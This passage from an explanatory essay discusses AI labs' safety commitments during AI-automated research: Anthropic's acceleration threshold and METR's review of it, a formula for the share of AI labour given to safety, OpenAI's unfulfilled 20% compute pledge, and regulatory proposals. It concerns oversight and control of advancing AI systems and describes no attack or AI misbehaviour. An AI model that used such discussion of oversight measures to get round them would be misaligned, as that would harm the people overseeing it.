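Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a report dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements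 can be true, since the report is about a single model and the later statement is about where the company's research is going.

The warning may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. Outsiders would have had even more trouble noticing. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its usual pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. In 2025, Cotra proposed that companies publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they had released a product.

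### Promises of labour and computing power

A company can have enough time and still do too little with it. If it gives a share s of its AI research labour to keeping successors trustworthy and the rest to capability research, the highest tax it can pay is

s / (1 − s)

A company that assigns 20% of its AI workers to safety can cover a tax of 25%, meaning safety work equal to 25% of all other work. In Cotra's example, a company assigns 100 of its 100,000 AI workers to safety, which covers a tax of only 0.1%. To cover the 1,000% tax that Greenblatt considers possible, a company would have to assign about 91% of its AI workers to safety.

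OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem its superalignment team was working on, over the next four years. In May 2024, Fortune magazine reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as the team's co-leader, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

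OpenAI's pledge covered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so safety's share would have shrunk even if the company had kept the pledge. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it has now will be less than 1% of what it has in three years. A pledge for the window would have to be a share of the computing power the company has at that time, and somebody outside the company would have to be able to check it.

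Cotra said in 2025 that the leading companies' plans gave no figures for the share of AI or human labour that would go to safety when AI began to automate research. Unless the companies publish such figures regularly, outsiders can't tell whether that share is rising. Investors may push against raising it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing for its stock sale to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI.

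A law could require every company to contribute, so that none would fear falling behind. Wiblin suggested making companies spend half of their computing power on safety, but Cotra doubted that regulators could enforce this. Much safety research looks like ordinary AI research, so auditors would need deep technical knowledge to tell whether a project counted as safety work. Kokotajlo supports limiting all research, for example by requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave 20% for research and development. Auditors may find that easier to measure, but the limit would also slow safety research unless companies gave it a larger share of the remaining computing power.
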